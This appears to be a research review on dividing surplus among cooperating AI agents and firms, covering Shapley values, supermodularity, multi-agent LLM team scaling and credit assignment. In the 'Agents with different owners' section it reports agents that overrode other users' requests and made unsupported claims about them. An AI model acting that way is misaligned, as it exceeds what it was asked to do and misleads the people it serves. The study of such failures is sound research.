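*Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (2024) describes a case in which sharing eliminates two firms' profits. Each firm tests the other's model on its own data and reports the errors, or the changes that would reduce them. In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, complete sharing made the two models equally good and drove both firms' payoffs to zero. This resembles price competition between identical products, where neither firm can charge more than its costs.

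*Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (2024) is more hopeful. It studies a theoretical market in which competing firms, such as makers of electric vehicles, could benefit from the shared model without contributing, and finds that this free-riding does not discourage rivals from contributing their information. Because both papers rely on theoretical markets, their disagreement mainly shows how much the results depend on what firms can charge for a better product. Neither paper is evidence about how real consortia of rivals behave.

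A more modest approach is to choose partners selectively. *FedCompetitors* (2023) maps which hospitals' data would help which others, marks the pairs that compete, and uses this information to set up collaborations. One hospital's data may improve another's model without the reverse being true.

### Adding agents to one owner's team

Researchers have recently measured what happens when more language-model agents work on a task. These agents are programs in which a language model plans, uses tools and exchanges messages. One person or company usually runs the whole team. For example, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its model Claude produced a computer-checked proof in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of Claude agents did the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude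 did it*.

The agents in a team like this can't leave or demand a share, so there are no proceeds to divide among them, and the owner only has to decide whether another agent is worth its cost. If each new agent adds less than the one before, the owner should stop when the next one would add less than it costs. If each adds more than the one before, the owner should use either very few agents or as many as possible.

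How much a team of agents helps depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools and computing budgets. The best result was an 80.8 percent improvement on financial analysis, which agents can split into parts. The worst was a 70 percent decline on planning problems, where each step depends on the last. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) also notes that teams tend to help with divisible work and can do worse when the steps are closely connected.

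Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to hurt performance once a single agent's success rate exceeds about 45 percent. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested this rule in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for airlines, shops and telecom companies. A team of three agents divided up the work of talking to the customer, using the database and checking company policy. The team scored 28 points below a single agent on average, and 13 and 22 points below in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. But the planning agent never saw the tool descriptions, so a better-designed team might have done better.

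When researchers vary the number of agents, the benefit usually levels off or reverses:

- *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that the gain from extra identical agents soon fell towards zero. Across seven benchmarks, two agents of different kinds matched or beat 16 identical ones.
- *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tried teams of one, three, five and seven on 16 research tasks. Larger teams generally did better, but three agents beat five with one model, and five eventually beat seven with another.
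- *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that accuracy on logical reasoning fell by 27.45 percent when a team using Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, grew from one agent to eight.

Identical agents add little partly because they give similar answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this in teams of up to 30 agents, using small open models. The agents answered a question, saw one another's answers and revised their own twice. If the correlation between any two agents' answers is ρ, N agents provide as much variety as

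N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. On hard arithmetic problems, the estimate of ρ was 0.57. At that level, the second agent adds the equivalent of 0.27 independent agents, and the next 28 together add only 0.44. When the agents instead re-examined their own answers without seeing anyone else's, a team of 30 had the variety of about six independent agents.

How agents work together can matter more than how many there are. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave 23 hard mathematics problems to agents using GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35 percent of the problems, and a team of four solved 57 percent. A system that explored alternative approaches and had a team check promising answers solved 78 percent.

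Other comparisons are less favourable. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tested six team designs on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1, and at most one did better than a matched single agent. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on building software, using the newer models GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in scores was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons.

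A coalition's worth is the most it can achieve, and a well-run team could leave unhelpful agents idle, so a fall in accuracy shows that the team worked together badly, not that its worth fell. The levelling-off is better evidence against supermodularity, but it applies to agents that all work on the same question. A score can't exceed 100 percent, so the contribution of each added agent can't keep rising. An owner with 30 separate questions could give one to each agent, and each would add about the same amount.

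Communication also works against supermodularity. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* found that the amount of text agents processed grew with the square of their number, as it would if every agent read every other agent's messages. In that case, each pair's communication reduces the surplus, as a negative link would, and the game is supermodular only if every pair gains at least that much from working together.

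### When information is useless alone

Contributions can rise if agents have pieces of information that make sense only together. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this directly with Claude Opus 4.8. The task was to estimate the state of a tiny world made up of random bits, each 0 or 1. In theory, agents should add the following amounts of information, in bits:

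| What the agents see | First agent adds | Second adds | Third adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One different bit each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A different pair of the three bits each | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One sees a coin toss, the other sees whether the coin matches a hidden bit | 0 | 1 | – |

The results were close to these predictions. In the last case, the second agent added about 0.9 bits more than it would have alone. More generally, an agent's contribution never rises as others join if the agents' signals are independent once the true state is known. It can rise if the signals must be combined to be useful, like two halves of a key.

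This experiment measured the value of combined information, not how well agents cooperate. Qian's "coalition" was one copy of the model that received all the signals, so no information was lost in communication and no agent could lie.

A separate part of the experiment suggests why agents might not share. Three agents observed the same bit through sensors of different reliability and bet against one another for 40 rounds. In at least four of the five runs, the agent with the most reliable sensor ended up with almost all the money. It would have lost this advantage by sharing its readings.

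### Agents with different owners

Dividing the surplus becomes a problem again when agents act for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users whose agents had to share resources such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them.

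The remedies depended on the setting. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. With the food orders, agents did better when they could not order until they had read their messages.

These results don't show whether the users would gain by cooperating, because the comparison was with a single shared agent. Rivals might not trust one agent with all their information. To find the surplus, one would have to measure what each user gets when the agents don't cooperate at all.

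The choice of comparison also matters in *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which treats pairs of language models as a coalition game. Each model sees half of a puzzle, which is not enough to determine the answer, and the two can talk before answering. Across 32 types of puzzle, pairs generally scored lower than one model that saw everything, and the weakest models' success rate fell by about half. Telling the models to ask questions, combine their information and recheck the answer recovered 38 percent of the loss.

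A mixed pair of models scored lower than two copies of the stronger one. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 out of 1, two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, and one of each scored 0.73. Sun and colleagues treat the score of an identical pair as the worth of one model alone, so adding GPT-4.1 nano to Claude lowers the worth by 0.14. The Shapley value gives Claude 0.62 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.11, and each share is less than that model's worth alone.

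Superadditivity in the usual sense is impossible here, because the pair would have to score at least 1.22 out of 1. Sun and colleagues use a weaker test, which requires only that a pair do at least as well as its better member, and all the mixed pairs fail it.

A single owner can give one model the whole puzzle, so that model is the right comparison for a single owner. Two companies that refuse to reveal their data can't do this, and without cooperation each has only half the puzzle. Compared with that, even an imperfect conversation between their agents probably creates a large surplus.

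*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) instead measures a coalition's worth per member. In its model, coordination costs make the grand coalition worth less per member than some smaller ones, even though it covers more capabilities. The game can still be supermodular when members differ. A strong agent may be worth more alone than a large group is worth per member, and still add more to that group than to a small one.

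### From credit to payment

Poddey and Scharmann point out that dividing a surplus is closely related to *credit assignment*, a problem in machine learning. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error, often from a single reward for the whole team. If the team succeeds, each agent needs some indication of how much its own actions helped.

Shapley-based methods estimate how much future reward each subgroup of agents could obtain from the current situation. They then average what an agent adds over the possible orders of joining, and use that average as the agent's learning signal. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2024) builds on the *Markov convex game*, which extends supermodular games to changing situations. In every situation in such a game, an agent adds at least as much future reward to a larger team as to a smaller team within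 it.

Under this assumption, the Shapley credits belong to a version of the core. Wang shows that finding credits in this core is equivalent to maximising the team's total reward. Since the agents can't leave, the purpose of the core here is instead to ensure that they can improve their own credits without working against the team.

In one of Wang's tests, several predators chase a prey. This test also shows how demanding the assumption is, because a third predator adds little to a pair that can already corner the prey. The method may still train the agents well in such cases, but the guarantee no longer applies. Wang also applied such methods to controlling the voltage in simulated electricity networks with solar panels.

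*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using Shapley credits as training signals for teams of language models, rather than as payments. When a team succeeds, the credits divide its reward among the agents, and an agent that made the result worse can receive a negative amount.

In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), self-interested language-model agents redistribute rewards according to their estimated contributions. In its example, two agents each choose between a door and a lever. The Shapley value gives them equal shares, which makes cooperation more attractive to both. With only two agents, however, superadditivity and supermodularity are the same, so the example can't show whether the method would work in a larger group.

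*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) suggests using Shapley values to set prices when agents belong to different providers. The calculation first subtracts each agent's running cost. An agent that adds 5 to every team but costs 6 to run would get a credit of −1. Like subtracting solo earnings, subtracting a fixed cost for each agent doesn't affect whether the game is supermodular.

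Software providers may be able to manipulate prices based on the Shapley value. Suppose a recogniser and a translator from different providers earn 10 together but nothing alone, so the Shapley value gives each 5. The translator's provider could split its program into two modules, both of which the service needs. Each of the three modules would then get 3.33, and that provider's share would rise to 6.67 even though the service was no better. The game is supermodular before and after the split. Treating each provider as one player would prevent this, provided everyone can tell who owns which agent.

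### Coopetition-Gym

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) provides 20 simulated environments for studying agents whose interests partly conflict. Each agent repeatedly chooses how much to cooperate. Users can train it on its own payoff, on a cooperative reward or, as in the Samsung–Sony model, on a mix of its own and its partners' payoffs. Varying the reward shows whether a learning method succeeds because of the method itself or the reward. Pant and Yu trained 16 methods in every environment with each type of reward, repeating each run with seven random seeds.

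Four of the environments represent relationships that Pant and Yu had modelled before, including the Samsung–Sony venture. The scores for matching the historical record now range from 82 to 98 percent, and the score for the Apache web server project has fallen from 100 percent (60 out of 60) to 87 percent.

Pant and Yu suggest that an AI agent's equivalent of loyalty is a reward that includes its teammates' results. A company can give its own agents such a reward to reduce free-riding among them, but it has much less reason to make them value a competitor's profit.

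Coopetition-Gym can show how agents behave under given payoffs, but its designers chose those payoffs, so it can't show whether a real surplus is supermodular. Testing that would require measuring what every possible subgroup achieves.
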